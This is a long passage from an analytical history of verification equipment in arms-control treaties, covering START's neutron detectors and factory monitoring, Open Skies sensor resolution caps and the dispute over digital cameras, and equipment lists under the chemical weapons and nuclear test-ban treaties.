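START permitted neutron detectors for one purpose, to demonstrate that "objects declared to be non-nuclear are non-nuclear". This was narrower than under the INF Treaty, where inspectors had taken neutron readings from armed missiles. Under START, inspectors could have an object measured only after the host had declared it non-nuclear, so if the declaration was true, the reading revealed nothing about a warhead. The detector was capable of measuring a warhead, so the limit was on its use. The host's escort enforced that limit by positioning the detector and taking the readings while the inspectors watched.

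The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the standing body in which START's parties settled technical questions, set out the detailed rules in a September 1995 agreement, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Before first using a detector, the inspecting party had to give the host one of each item in the set, except the radioactive calibration source, to examine or buy. The host had 30 days to say whether it would permit the equipment. When more sets arrived at the airport, the host had five days to examine them and could partly dismantle them in the inspecting party's presence. The inspecting party could then test the detectors again to check that the examination had not damaged them.

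At the inspection site, the escort took two background readings at least ten metres from the object. If their average was B counts, the threshold for the object was

T = B + 4√B

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, for instance, the threshold was 140. The escort then took two readings at each point that the inspectors had chosen, up to four on a cruise missile or its container, and compared their average with the threshold.

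Random counts vary by roughly the square root of their expected number. The difference between two averages, each of two readings, has a standard deviation of about √B. The threshold is therefore four standard deviations above the background, and an object that emits no neutrons would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 checks. The rules also required a background below 450 counts. The escort chose where to measure the background, and a place with a higher count would have raised the threshold and made a weak source easier to miss.

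A host could also hide a weapon by lining its container with material that absorbs neutrons. To check for this, the escort placed the calibration source inside the empty container and measured it from outside, then repeated the measurement at the same distance without the container. If fewer than half the neutrons got through, the inspectors recorded it. The calibration source was therefore also used to test containers, which the equipment list did not show. An itemised equipment list shows every function only if it comes with rules on how each item is used.

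### Cameras and telephone lines at the factory gate

Annex 9 covers the equipment for permanent monitoring of missile factories. According to the American commentary, the United States could monitor Votkinsk and Pavlograd, and the Soviet Union could monitor Promontory in Utah. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal* has much broader lists than Annex 8 and often gives no quantities. The American list includes personal computers, scanners, tape drives and software, with no limit on what the software may do.

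The cameras had to have an agreed, fixed field of view, and the Soviet cameras for measuring vehicles also had to stand within 50 metres of the route. But the American list includes an adjustable mounting head, so someone could presumably have turned a camera towards something else. The rule for hand-held radios was stricter, because the radios had to be incapable of operating on any frequency except the single one the parties had agreed. The escort could check this at any time.

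Monitors could send data home over two dedicated telephone lines, with satellite equipment as a backup if a fax to their embassy would not go through within 20 minutes. They had to send monitoring data unencrypted, so the host could read it and check whether it contained more than the parties had agreed. Anyone else who tapped the line could also have read it, which may be why the annex barred monitors from sending it over the ordinary commercial line.

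The American list includes data authentication devices, which protected the evidence without encrypting it by confirming that a signal reaching the operations centre came from the camera or sensor. The Soviet list has no such devices.

### What the commission changed

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could change the protocol without a treaty amendment if the change did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. Its agreements on equipment state that they improve the protocol's "viability and effectiveness", the same test as in the INF Treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission had five members: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under rules the commission adopted in October 1992, if a government received the text of an agreement and sent neither an acceptance nor an objection, the others could treat it as bound, unless a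 signatory had excluded that agreement from the rule.

The footnotes in the State Department's text of Annex 8 cite Agreements 19, 25, 34 and 40 as the sources of its changed passages. At least two more agreements, 24 and 54, changed the equipment lists. The commission later replaced the text of Agreement 24, and Agreement 54 came after 2002.

| Agreement | Main change to the equipment rules | Kind of change |
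|---|---|---|
| 19 | New steps for testing and reading the host's satellite receivers | Procedure |
| 24 | Rules and named models for neutron detectors at weapons storage areas | Procedure and parts |
| 25 | Bomber-exhibition equipment also covers exhibitions of non-nuclear cruise missiles | New use |
| 34 (1995) | Detector rules, now in a new Annex 15, also cover re-entry vehicle inspections | Procedure and parts |
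| 40 (1997) | Makers' names removed, Russian detector set cut, Soviet list of site-survey tools | Parts, and probably new instruments |
| 54 (2005) | New Russian detector | Parts |

Agreement 25 was the clearest extension of the equipment's purpose, but a small one. The 1991 protocol already provided for exhibitions of long-range non-nuclear cruise missiles, so the commission seems to have been supplying equipment for an event that the negotiators had left off the equipment list. It is unclear whether the neutron detectors in this part of the annex came with Agreement 25 or were there from the start.

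The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Changes to Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* (Agreement 40) lists 15 entries for survey equipment for the Soviet side, including a fence vibration meter, a magnetograph and an oscillograph. Earlier versions of the annex appear to have had a survey list only for the Americans. If so, Agreement 40 added more kinds of instrument than any other agreement in the table. But these instruments were for studying a site before installing a monitoring system, and gave inspectors no new way to examine a missile.

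The Russian neutron detector set changed size twice while its function stayed the same. Agreement 34 allowed a set of 21 pieces, including two detectors, two calculators and four manuals. Agreement 40 reduced it to 12 pieces with one detector. Agreement 54 raised it to 23 pieces, including six spare batteries (text in Scoop, *Document Signed on Replacement of Radiation Detection Equipment*, 2005).

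Agreement 54 made inspections faster. The older Russian model took 1,000 seconds for each count, and the new one took 150. Checking four points on a cruise missile required ten counts, two for the background and eight for the missile. For teams still using the older model, the total counting time therefore fell from almost three hours to 25 minutes.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission also changed how precisely it named parts. Its *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment at Weapons Storage Areas*, or Agreement 24, specifies a Maglite-type torch by model number and a Hewlett-Packard HP-27s calculator. Agreement 34 allowed a second Hewlett-Packard model for re-entry vehicle inspections. Agreement 40 removed the makers' names, so an inspecting party could replace a calculator or even a detector without asking five governments to sign a new text. The host was then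 less certain what would arrive, although it could still examine the detectors. In 2005 the parties restored the names for the Russian set, including the Casio calculator.

On this evidence, the commission certainly added one use, and probably one group of instruments, between 1991 and 2005. It kept at least one of its early agreements confidential, so it may have added more. Most of the growth was in procedure. The protocol had 12 annexes in 1991, and the new Annex 15 contained only rules for equipment that inspectors could already use.

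### A loophole or a veto?

Eight of the lists in Annex 9 end with "Other equipment, as agreed" by or between the parties. Annex 8 has a similar entry for American monitors. These entries allow additions to the lists, but a host could keep out any new item by refusing to agree. Even without these entries, the parties could have added equipment through the commission.

The phrase "other equipment" makes an addition easier once the host is willing. It doesn't specify who must agree for each government or whether they must publish the result. By contrast, Annex 8 requires the parties to agree within the commission on a device for weighing new types of missile. They had settled the device's function, but the 2002 text still didn't specify the instrument or how to use it. Under "other equipment", officials could settle both the function and the instrument without leaving a public record. A host's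 negotiators might accept something that its legislature, or a later government, would have refused.

Annex 7 also gave the host a much stronger veto. If an escort concluded that a piece of factory-monitoring equipment "can perform, or does perform" functions unconnected with monitoring, the host could impound it, even after installation. The monitors could object, and the governments could take the dispute to the commission, but the equipment stayed out of use in the meantime. The rule limited what a device could do as well as how people used it, and it applied to equipment already on the list.

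The rule was too strong if taken literally. A personal computer can perform many functions unconnected with missiles, so an escort could have impounded any computer on the American list. The system depended on hosts not doing this. A host that wanted to obstruct monitoring could have cited the rule as a treaty clause and used it much as the Soviets had used their right of approval at Votkinsk in 1990.

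The veto in "other equipment, as agreed" therefore worked well enough for a host that wanted to keep new functions out, but the inspecting party could still ask again. The American commentary suggests a likely request. If a monitored factory began making a missile that was outside the treaty's limits but as large as the ones inspectors were counting, the parties would have to agree in the commission on further checks before the first one left. These might include "non-damaging imaging", which CargoScan did under the INF Treaty, and a host that refused would have had its missile held up at the gate.

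### What New START kept and dropped

START expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both governments wanted a simpler, cheaper system that interfered less with military operations. Senator Jon Kyl warned in November 2009 that without START the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service points out that some information useful to intelligence analysts is unnecessary for verifying a treaty. An inspecting party therefore has a reason to resist cuts to equipment even when what remains is enough to check the treaty's limits.

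New START ended permanent monitoring at missile factories, so Annex 9's cameras, fence sensors and operations centres were no longer needed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that the treaty also dropped the list of suspect sites and the inspection rules specific to mobile missiles. This was the largest reduction in monitoring equipment in this history so far, and it happened when the parties replaced the whole treaty. The commission's earlier agreements had cut spare parts but had never ended a whole kind of monitoring.

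The parties kept the neutron check. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently taken a new detector to Russia for the first time. Sandia National Laboratories, which had also designed the detector on START's American list, developed the new one for the same purpose, to confirm that objects were not nuclear.

Under the new treaty, some other equipment was approved by default. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* required each party to tell the other which types of aeroplane would carry its inspectors, and a type counted as agreed unless the other party objected within ten days. This saved negotiating time, but the host had to spot any problem within those ten days.

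Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the single five-year extension it allowed.

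## Open Skies and its limits on sensor performance, 1992 to 2020

START's closed lists named the items inspectors could bring. The *Treaty on Open Skies*, which 25 states signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, also limited the equipment's performance. It allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with cameras, infrared scanners and radar. It set a *capability cap*, a numerical limit on performance, for each type of sensor. A camera, for instance, could have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres.

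In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air to guard against surprise attack, but the Soviet Union refused. President George Bush revived the proposal in May 1989 and extended it to the other members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

The Open Skies flights were meant to build general confidence rather than check a limit on particular weapons, so it was hard to say what the sensors had to do. CargoScan, by contrast, had to measure a rocket stage, and nobody could argue that it needed to do much more. According to a second 1991 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, negotiators could not easily define a goal such as reducing tensions in concrete terms, which made it easier for the Soviet team to stall.

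### From any sensor to four

In December 1989 NATO proposed to allow every kind of imaging sensor and to ban only equipment for intercepting signals. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only cameras. The two sides met in Ottawa in February 1990 and agreed on little. In Budapest that spring, the Western draft listed eleven types of sensor, including air samplers, magnetometers and gravity meters, according to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004).

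In Budapest, the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to radar. The Ottawa communiqué had promised equipment "capable in all circumstances" of serving the treaty's goals, and ordinary cameras cannot take pictures through cloud or in the dark. But the radar the Soviets offered would have shown only objects about the size of a building. The table compares the two sides' positions with the final caps; smaller numbers mean finer detail. It draws on the Office of Technology Assessment and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), which reports testimony from the chief American negotiator, John Hawes.

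| Sensor | NATO position | Soviet position | Cap in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 15 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanners | 30 cm | None allowed | 50 cm |
| Imaging radar | 3 m | None allowed, then 10 m | 3 m |

The negotiators eventually agreed on a concrete task for optical cameras, which the treaty's goals had not set. An analyst should be able to tell a tank from a truck, but not one model of tank from another. A resolution of 30 centimetres was enough for this. Soviet officers knew that American satellites could capture finer detail, but they did not want two dozen governments to have such images as well. Some Western officials worried that terrorists might get hold of the images.

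The Soviets resisted infrared scanners because they thought images at a resolution of 30 centimetres would help someone plan an attack. They accepted 50 centimetres, on condition that nobody used the scanners in the treaty's first three years without the observed state's consent.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributes the treaty's cap on radar performance mainly to American worries about exporting anything better. The US Defense Nuclear Agency then had to develop a dependable radar that performed no better than the cap allowed. *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies*, a US Air Force paper, covers engineering sensors to a resolution fixed by treaty.

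The Americans had limited their own sensors because of a promise to Eastern Europe. Early in the talks, the East European governments, which no longer wanted to depend on Soviet equipment, won agreement that every member would have access to equally capable sensors. Because the most advanced Western sensors were under export controls, NATO could use only what it was willing to sell to every member. Article IV of the treaty requires sensors to be "commercially available to all States Parties".

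The caps also helped to settle who could see the images. NATO at first wanted to keep its images within the alliance, because a country that saw them could learn to hide its forces better. Once everyone knew the permitted resolution, any government could calculate what the images would show, so keeping them secret no longer protected much. Under the treaty, every member can buy a copy of the images from any flight.

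The talks had stalled after Budapest. According to Thomson's *The Treaty on Open Skies*, a Canadian official took a new NATO offer to Moscow in April 1991. NATO would share its data, limit itself to sensors that everyone could buy, and let the observed country supply the aircraft. In return, the Soviets would accept sensors good enough to be militarily useful, open all their airspace, and pay the costs if they insisted on using their own aircraft. Moscow responded favourably that November, three months after the failed coup against Gorbachev.

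Sensors were still among the unsettled subjects at Christmas. Canada and Hungary had held a trial flight in January 1990, before the talks began, but chose to fly without sensors. The flight showed that air traffic controllers could handle an unusual route and that Hungarian inspectors needed about four and a half hours to search the aircraft, but it produced no photographs to show what 30-centimetre resolution looked like.

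### What Article IV allows

Article IV permits only four categories of sensor: optical panoramic and framing cameras, video cameras with real-time display, infrared line scanners, and sideways-looking radar. It then sets resolution caps, including 30 centimetres for both optical and video cameras. An aircraft can carry no more than one panoramic camera and three framing cameras, one pointing down and one to each side. The radar can cover a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide and cannot look to both sides at once.

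Other paragraphs of the article address secret collection. The sensors must have covers or similar devices that can be removed or operated only from outside the aircraft, so that the crew cannot take pictures on the way to or from the observation flight. The article prohibits collecting, processing, retransmitting or recording electronic signals, except as needed for the aircraft and its agreed sensors to work. It also bans equipment for doing so from the aircraft, but a host can enforce that ban only if it can find the equipment.

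Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, warned that a tiny sensor could collect a great deal of unrelated information and that inspectors would have trouble finding it. The Open Skies Treaty addressed this concern with the "taxi option", which lets the observed country insist that visitors use its aircraft. START similarly had the host supply satellite receivers. To keep a host from offering a poorly equipped aircraft, Article IV of the Open Skies Treaty requires a taxi to carry every category of sensor at the maximum permitted capability, although the treaty relaxed this requirement for the first few years.

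The treaty provides two ways to change the equipment. Under paragraph 3, the Open Skies Consultative Commission can approve new categories of sensor, and improvements to existing ones, by consensus and without a formal amendment. Under paragraph 12, each state may remove, replace or add sensors on its own aircraft after 90 days' notice, if the new sensor passes certification. The new sensor must still belong to a permitted category and stay within the cap.

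American officials expected to use paragraph 3. The treaty's preamble mentions environmental protection as a possible new field, and the Senate committee listed air samplers, laser radars and sensors for many wavelengths as candidates. When the Senate consented to the treaty in August 1993, it required the president to give it 30 days' notice and a cost-benefit analysis before approving any new type of sensor or change in capability, Thomson reports. START's commission had been able to change equipment rules without such a check. Dunay and colleagues' list of Open Skies equipment from May 2004 includes no environmental sensors, and the growth in requirements that caused trouble came from replacing a camera.

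### Controlling a camera through its height

A camera records finer detail at lower heights. The treaty's members could therefore enforce the cap by setting a minimum height for each camera, below which nobody could use it. A state could then keep a camera capable of recording finer detail than the cap allowed.

Annex D left the method for calculating this height to the commission, which adopted a formula on 29 June 1992. An aircraft photographs a calibration target on the ground, and analysts need at least five images. The minimum height is the average, over all the images, of

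H × (30 / L) × (0.4 / K)^0.45

Here H is the aircraft's height in metres when it took the image, L is the resolution the analysts measured, in centimetres, and K is the contrast between black and white in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor equals 1 when the image has the agreed contrast of 0.4.

Suppose that a camera resolves 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres at the agreed contrast. Its minimum height is then 1,000 × 30 / 20, or 1,500 metres. If the image had a contrast of 0.6 instead, the target would have been easier to see, and the 20-centimetre figure would overstate the camera's performance at the agreed contrast. The last factor, about 0.83 in this case, corrects for this and lowers the minimum height to 1,250 metres.

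States carried out the measurement jointly. The state presenting an aircraft for certification gave the others 60 days' notice, and up to 40 of their experts could examine the aircraft and its sensors and watch a test flight. The German calibration target had 19 pairs of black bars on a white background, narrowing by about 11 per cent from one pair to the next, from 50 centimetres wide to 6.25. Ten inspectors from different countries looked at the film negative through a magnifier, and each judged which was the narrowest pair they could distinguish.

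The procedure also settled what 30 centimetres meant. Article II of the treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance at which two close objects look separate. The commission decided that this was the width of one bar in the narrowest group that an inspector could make out. Specialists in aerial photography usually count a bar together with the equally wide white gap next to it, which gives 60 centimetres. Dunay and colleagues report that many participants were disappointed to learn that the images would be less detailed than they had expected. Some negotiators probably had the coarser standard in mind all along, and the Senate committee's report treats the two figures as equivalent. Even so, a test procedure written three months after signature made a twofold difference to the detail a camera could show, without changing the number in the treaty.

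A state with a better camera could still fly higher and photograph more ground at the permitted resolution. The American aircraft's vertical camera covered a strip 2.2 kilometres wide from 1,456 metres in one configuration, and 3.1 kilometres wide from 2,104 metres in another. Russia's cameras could not reach the required resolution from high altitude, so the Senate committee expected American crews to see much less ground when they flew on a Russian aircraft under the treaty's taxi option.

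Enforcement relied on monitors from the observed country, who flew on the aircraft and could forbid the use of a sensor if the aircraft dropped below that sensor's minimum height. The Senate committee warned that checking the exact height and camera angle in flight would not be easy. If the crew took forbidden pictures, the observed country could protest, but the treaty gave it no procedure short of force for stopping the pictures from leaving. In practice, members tolerated resolutions between 25 and 35 centimetres because neither atmospheric conditions nor the altimeters were perfectly predictable.

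A minimum height therefore restricts how the crew may use the camera without reducing the camera's capability. The camera in the example would still resolve 20 centimetres if the crew flew at 1,000 metres and nobody stopped them.

### Film runs out

The treaty did not come into force until 1 January 2002, because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify it. It required optical cameras to use black-and-white film, and Annex D required inspectors to read resolution from the "original film negative". By 2002, electronic cameras, some of which recorded in colour, were replacing film cameras on the commercial market. Air forces could expect film, and the laboratories that developed it, to become harder to find.

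During the treaty talks, Russia objected to "electro-optical sensors", the broad category that includes digital cameras. Dunay and colleagues attribute this to Russia's weakness in the technology. American satellites had used such sensors since the 1970s, while most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s. The negotiators settled on the narrower category of video cameras, which Western governments accepted because it left room to add electro-optical sensors later.

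The members began discussing digital cameras in 2007, and in 2014 they approved a Russian An-30B aircraft equipped with them. Russia had caught up, and now American officers objected. Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, wrote to a member of Congress that the treaty had become a critical part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. In March 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House subcommittee that Russia could use the flights to study American bases, ports and other infrastructure. He was worried about the amount of data and what analysts could do with it after a flight.

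The dispute came up again in September 2018, when experts met to certify the digital cameras on another Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON. The American team refused to approve the aircraft. Under Annex D, an aircraft cannot fly observation missions while the states taking part in its certification disagree about the certification report, so a single state could block those flights. The United States later reversed its decision.

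### Had the camera gained a function?

Russia could argue that nothing important had changed. The resolution limit was still 30 centimetres. A digital camera that resolved finer detail than the film camera it replaced had a higher minimum altitude, so its images showed no more detail on the ground. American monitors could sit beside the operators, and the United States could obtain copies of all the images. The host also had at least 72 hours' notice before the visitors arrived, which the Congressional Research Service (2016) describes as time to suspend sensitive exercises. Satellite companies already sold sharper images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

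The Americans' best argument was that the cap measured only one property of an image. The bar test shows how small a high-contrast object can be before it disappears. It is a poor measure of how well a camera separates similar shades of grey in a shadow, or how precisely an analyst can locate a building. Digital images also make some kinds of analysis much easier. For example, if an analyst aligns and averages four overlapping pictures, the random noise falls by half, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures. Faint objects become easier to see, although each picture has passed the same test.

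Processing can even affect the test. Dunay and colleagues reproduce a video image of the German calibration target, taken from 900 metres, before and after computer processing. In the processed version, the last pair of bars the camera resolved is clearly recognisable. If inspectors certify a camera from unprocessed images, they may set its minimum height too low, because analysts will later see more detail in the processed ones. Inspectors could test processed images instead, but analysts can keep the images, as they could keep CargoScan's tapes, and process them years later with better software.

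Film had some of the same problem, which weakens this argument. An analyst can scan a good negative, then sharpen the image, measure it and combine it with other pictures. Digital cameras removed the scanning step and the delay for developing film, and they probably preserved more detail in the shadows, but nobody in the public dispute appears to have quantified these gains.

There is better evidence that the flights were useful to Russia in the first place. When the Russian parliament was considering the treaty in 2001, an analytical note estimated that one part of the imagery alone would add 6 to 7 per cent to the information Russia collected. Dunay and colleagues explain that Russia's satellites had lower resolution than America's, so Russia particularly valued pictures showing detail of 30 to 60 centimetres. Haney and Stewart had reason to think that Russia learned something from flying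 over the United States. But the estimate dates from before the digital cameras, so much of what they objected to had been part of the treaty since 1992.

The change of camera was a form of requirement creep that the cap could not stop. Russia needed only a modern replacement for a part that was becoming obsolete, not a new category of sensor or finer resolution. Under START, a replacement neutron detector produced the same result more quickly, but a digital camera produces a different kind of record, and its usefulness depends on software that no inspector on the aircraft can examine. A cap written in 1992 could have covered more of this if it had also limited the number of grey levels, the overlap between pictures or how long a state could keep them, though each extra limit would have given the inspectors something else to test.

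### The withdrawals

The United States announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and left on 22 November. Its formal complaints were mostly about where its aircraft could fly. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It had also barred aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty prohibits flights that close to a border only when the neighbouring state is not a member. Russia regarded the two regions as independent states, while the United States regarded them as part of Georgia, which was a member.

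Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too, and its withdrawal took effect that December. It said it was leaving because the remaining members had not guaranteed that they would stop passing images to the United States. The caps had helped make data sharing acceptable in 1992.

The dispute over digital cameras probably made it easier for Washington to leave the treaty, though the cameras were not the legal ground for either withdrawal and the United States had already approved the Russian aircraft it had tried to block. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to plan precision strikes on American and European infrastructure, which was close to what Stewart had feared in 2016. The United States gained little from the flights that could outweigh this concern, because its own satellites already took more detailed images than the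 cap allowed. In 1993 the Senate committee had expected the flights to offer the country "little of value" in information, at least at first, and had thought the main benefit would go to allies without satellites.

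## Approved equipment under the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties since 1993

Under the treaties described so far, a host usually had to worry about instruments built and packed by a rival. Two treaties of the 1990s put international secretariats in charge of the instruments instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a similar body in Vienna but is still not in force.

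A secretariat has less reason than a rival state to hide an extra circuit in a detector. But its inspectors come from many countries, so a host can't assume that what they learn will stay inside the organisation. The host therefore still wants a short list of permitted functions, and it now has to agree on that list with all the other members.

### The chemical inspectors' list

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the secretariat prepares and updates a list of approved equipment, and the conference of member states approves the list. The secretariat keeps the equipment, calibrates it and protects it against alteration. When inspectors arrive in a country, the host may check that each item matches its approved description and carries the secretariat's authentication documents and devices, and may exclude any item that doesn't. Otherwise the host must admit whatever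 approved equipment the secretariat considers necessary for the inspection.

The planners of test-ban inspections later borrowed the format of the OPCW's list. Sweeney (2011), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19*, describes the format as a table with columns for an item's description, operational requirements, technical specifications, certification and calibration. START's rules named particular models of pocket calculator, but a list in the OPCW's format can describe what an item must do and how well, so a secretariat can buy a new model without asking the members again.

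The gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer is one of the chemical inspectors' most revealing instruments. The chromatograph sends a vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and the sample's compounds emerge at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, producing a pattern that usually identifies the compound. A sample from a chemical plant could therefore reveal a company's products and manufacturing methods as well as any trace of nerve agent.

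To prevent this, inspectors can run the instrument in a restricted mode. The software compares the patterns with a reference database limited to chemicals relevant to the convention, reports any matches and withholds everything else. This is a form of *measurement restriction*, in which an instrument records or displays only the data relevant to a treaty.

The database is in effect part of the function list, because adding a compound's pattern lets the instrument look for that compound without any change to the hardware or the equipment list. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, approves additions, so governments control this kind of expansion too. They sometimes have good reason to expand the database. In November 2019, for example, the convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to its schedules of controlled chemicals. An instrument in restricted mode could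 report those agents only if its database contained their patterns.

The restriction can also leave a result unsettled. If an industrial compound produces a pattern close to that of a banned one, the full data might show which compound is present, but a host with trade secrets has a reason to withhold that data.

### Who approves the test-ban equipment

The test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, sets rules for inspection equipment at three levels in Part II of its Protocol (CTBTO, 2023). Paragraph 69 names the permitted techniques, such as aftershock monitoring, radiation measurement and drilling, and inspectors may use no others. Under paragraph 36, the conference of member states approves a list of equipment at its first session, and any member may propose items. The mandate for each inspection then lists the equipment the team will bring.

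The list of techniques is closed, and some techniques become available only in stages. For the first 25 days, inspectors may not use ground-penetrating radar or active seismic surveys, in which they make their own vibrations to look for underground cavities. To use either, they need the treaty's Executive Council to approve the continuation of the inspection. Drilling needs a separate approval. Paragraph 37 is looser, since it allows core equipment for the listed techniques and "auxiliary equipment" that an effective and timely inspection needs.

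Under paragraphs 38 to 40, the secretariat certifies that the equipment has been calibrated, maintained and protected, and attaches seals. It looks after the equipment it holds permanently, but it can also arrange for member states to provide items from the list, which those states maintain and calibrate. A host could therefore still face an internationally sealed instrument that came from a rival's laboratory.

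Under paragraph 51, the inspected state may exclude equipment only if it does not conform to the inspection mandate or lacks the secretariat's approval and certification. The US government's reading of the Protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, is that a host may not exclude an approved item that the mandate lists. This right to exclude equipment is much weaker than the host's 45-day review under the 1990 protocol on weapon tests. Under the test-ban treaty, the host must check the equipment and get people and equipment to the inspection area within 36 hours of the team's arrival. That is long enough to examine seals and documents but not to take a detector apart. A state that wants thorough host certification has to get it before any inspection, while the members are deciding what goes on the list of approved equipment.

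What the host cannot exclude it may still restrict, under the rules on "managed access" in paragraphs 88 to 96.

| Paragraphs | What the inspected state may do | What it owes the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Make the final decision on any access | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the mandate in another way |
| 89 | Cover sensitive equipment; limit radiation measurements and sample analysis to what is relevant | Nothing further, but it may protect only sensitive places and unrelated confidential information |
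| 90–91 | Keep inspectors out of most buildings until the inspection has been continued | Access after that, if inspectors show that they need it, though it may impose limits |
| 92–96 | Declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 in total | A view of the open ground from the boundary, and entry for some inspectors if they show that they need it |

The restricted sites could take up 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area, which is 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary of a restricted site.

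### A list that is still a draft

The conference cannot approve the equipment list until the treaty comes into force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. Nine of them have not, including Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The commission began work on the list in 1997, and its secretariat eventually proposed a first comprehensive draft covering every permitted technique except drilling. Governments were reviewing the draft when *Development of the first comprehensive draft list of equipment* (Malich, Blanchard and colleagues, 2021) described its history.

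The 2011 workshop on the list shows that the drafters found it difficult to decide how specific its entries should be. Seismologists wanted entries specific enough to match to the equipment in a mandate, but general enough that minor upgrades would not need new approval. They gave new firmware, the software built into a device, as an example of a minor upgrade. For an inspected state, however, new firmware may be the most significant change, because it can give a recorder a new function without altering its appearance.

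Experts at the workshop added a wind gauge, a laser range finder and a spectrometer for analysing gamma rays on the spot to the list. They removed a hand-held tool for surveying alpha and beta radiation, which they thought impractical and unnecessary, and the instant camera, since the screen on a digital camera does the same job. Sweeney reports that one group generally preferred items that combine several functions, because inspectors would have less to carry. Such items make sense for someone walking across a desert, but they are harder for a host to examine.

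The experts tried to limit what digital cameras could do. The draft specifications require removable memory cards that are protected against rewriting, and they prohibit permanent storage inside the camera. Users must be able to disable any Bluetooth or wi-fi on the larger still camera. The experts also decided that the memory card would count as the "photographic original", a term the treaty's negotiators had chosen when cameras used film. The host has the right to keep originals, so it can keep the card.

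The equipment kept changing while the list was still a draft. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the first use of distributed acoustic sensing in an inspection setting, with much of the technical support provided by China. The technique turns a fibre-optic cable into a long row of vibration sensors. Canada agreed to supply two gamma-ray imagers that detect radiation from every direction. Contractors were designing a prototype to detect argon-37, a radioactive gas produced by underground nuclear explosions.

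Most of these fit easily under a technique in paragraph 69. One new method, measuring "spontaneous potential", fits less obviously. The secretariat bought equipment for it and classes it as a form of electrical conductivity measurement, which the treaty permits. But the method reads voltages that occur naturally in the ground, while a conductivity survey usually passes a current through the ground. No host is likely to lose a secret this way, but the example shows that a closed list of techniques can admit new methods when its entries are broad. The secretariat also upgraded its equipment for the first flight over an inspection area to record sound as well as video and position. The Protocol allows field glasses, location finders, video cameras and hand-held still cameras on that flight. A strict host might question the sound recorder, and the secretariat could presumably answer that it is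 auxiliary equipment or part of the video camera.

### Seventeen radionuclides

Radiation measurements posed a harder problem. Each kind of radioactive atom, or radionuclide, emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a high-resolution germanium detector produces a spectrum with peaks at those energies. If an underground explosion has leaked, inspectors may find its fission products on the ground by looking for their peaks. But the spectrum also contains peaks from any other radionuclides nearby, and a weapons site may have uranium-235 or plutonium-239 for reasons unrelated to a recent test.

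Paragraph 89(b) lets the host limit these measurements to the types and energies of radiation relevant to the inspection. *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System Development* (Caffrey, Egger and colleagues, 2015) lists the 17 radionuclides that the commission's technical working group chose: barium-140, caesium-134 and -137, cerium-141 and -144, iodine-131 and -132, lanthanum-140, molybdenum-99, neodymium-147, niobium-95, praseodymium-144, rhodium-106, ruthenium-103, technetium-99m, tellurium-132 and zirconium-95.

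An early paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, was based on an American proposal. Not counting gases, which need other instruments, the proposal listed five radionuclides, or seven with the decay products that accompany two of them. The final list includes all seven and ten more.

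Inspectors might arrive within weeks of an explosion or up to two years later, and the dominant fission products change over that time. Barium-140 is prominent in the first months, zirconium-95 somewhat later and cerium-144 after about a year. The shorter list already included all three, so the additions mostly give inspectors more evidence and more ways to rule out an innocent source. For example, the two forms of caesium help to distinguish reactor waste from bomb debris, because reactors make much more caesium-134 than bombs do.

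Permitted data can also reveal something unrelated to the treaty. Osiris, an American instrument with measurement restrictions, displays the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how heavily a reactor has used its fuel. A host that operates a military reactor might prefer not to share this information, but the restrictions don't hide it because both radionuclides are on the permitted list.

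### Filtering the data or never recording them

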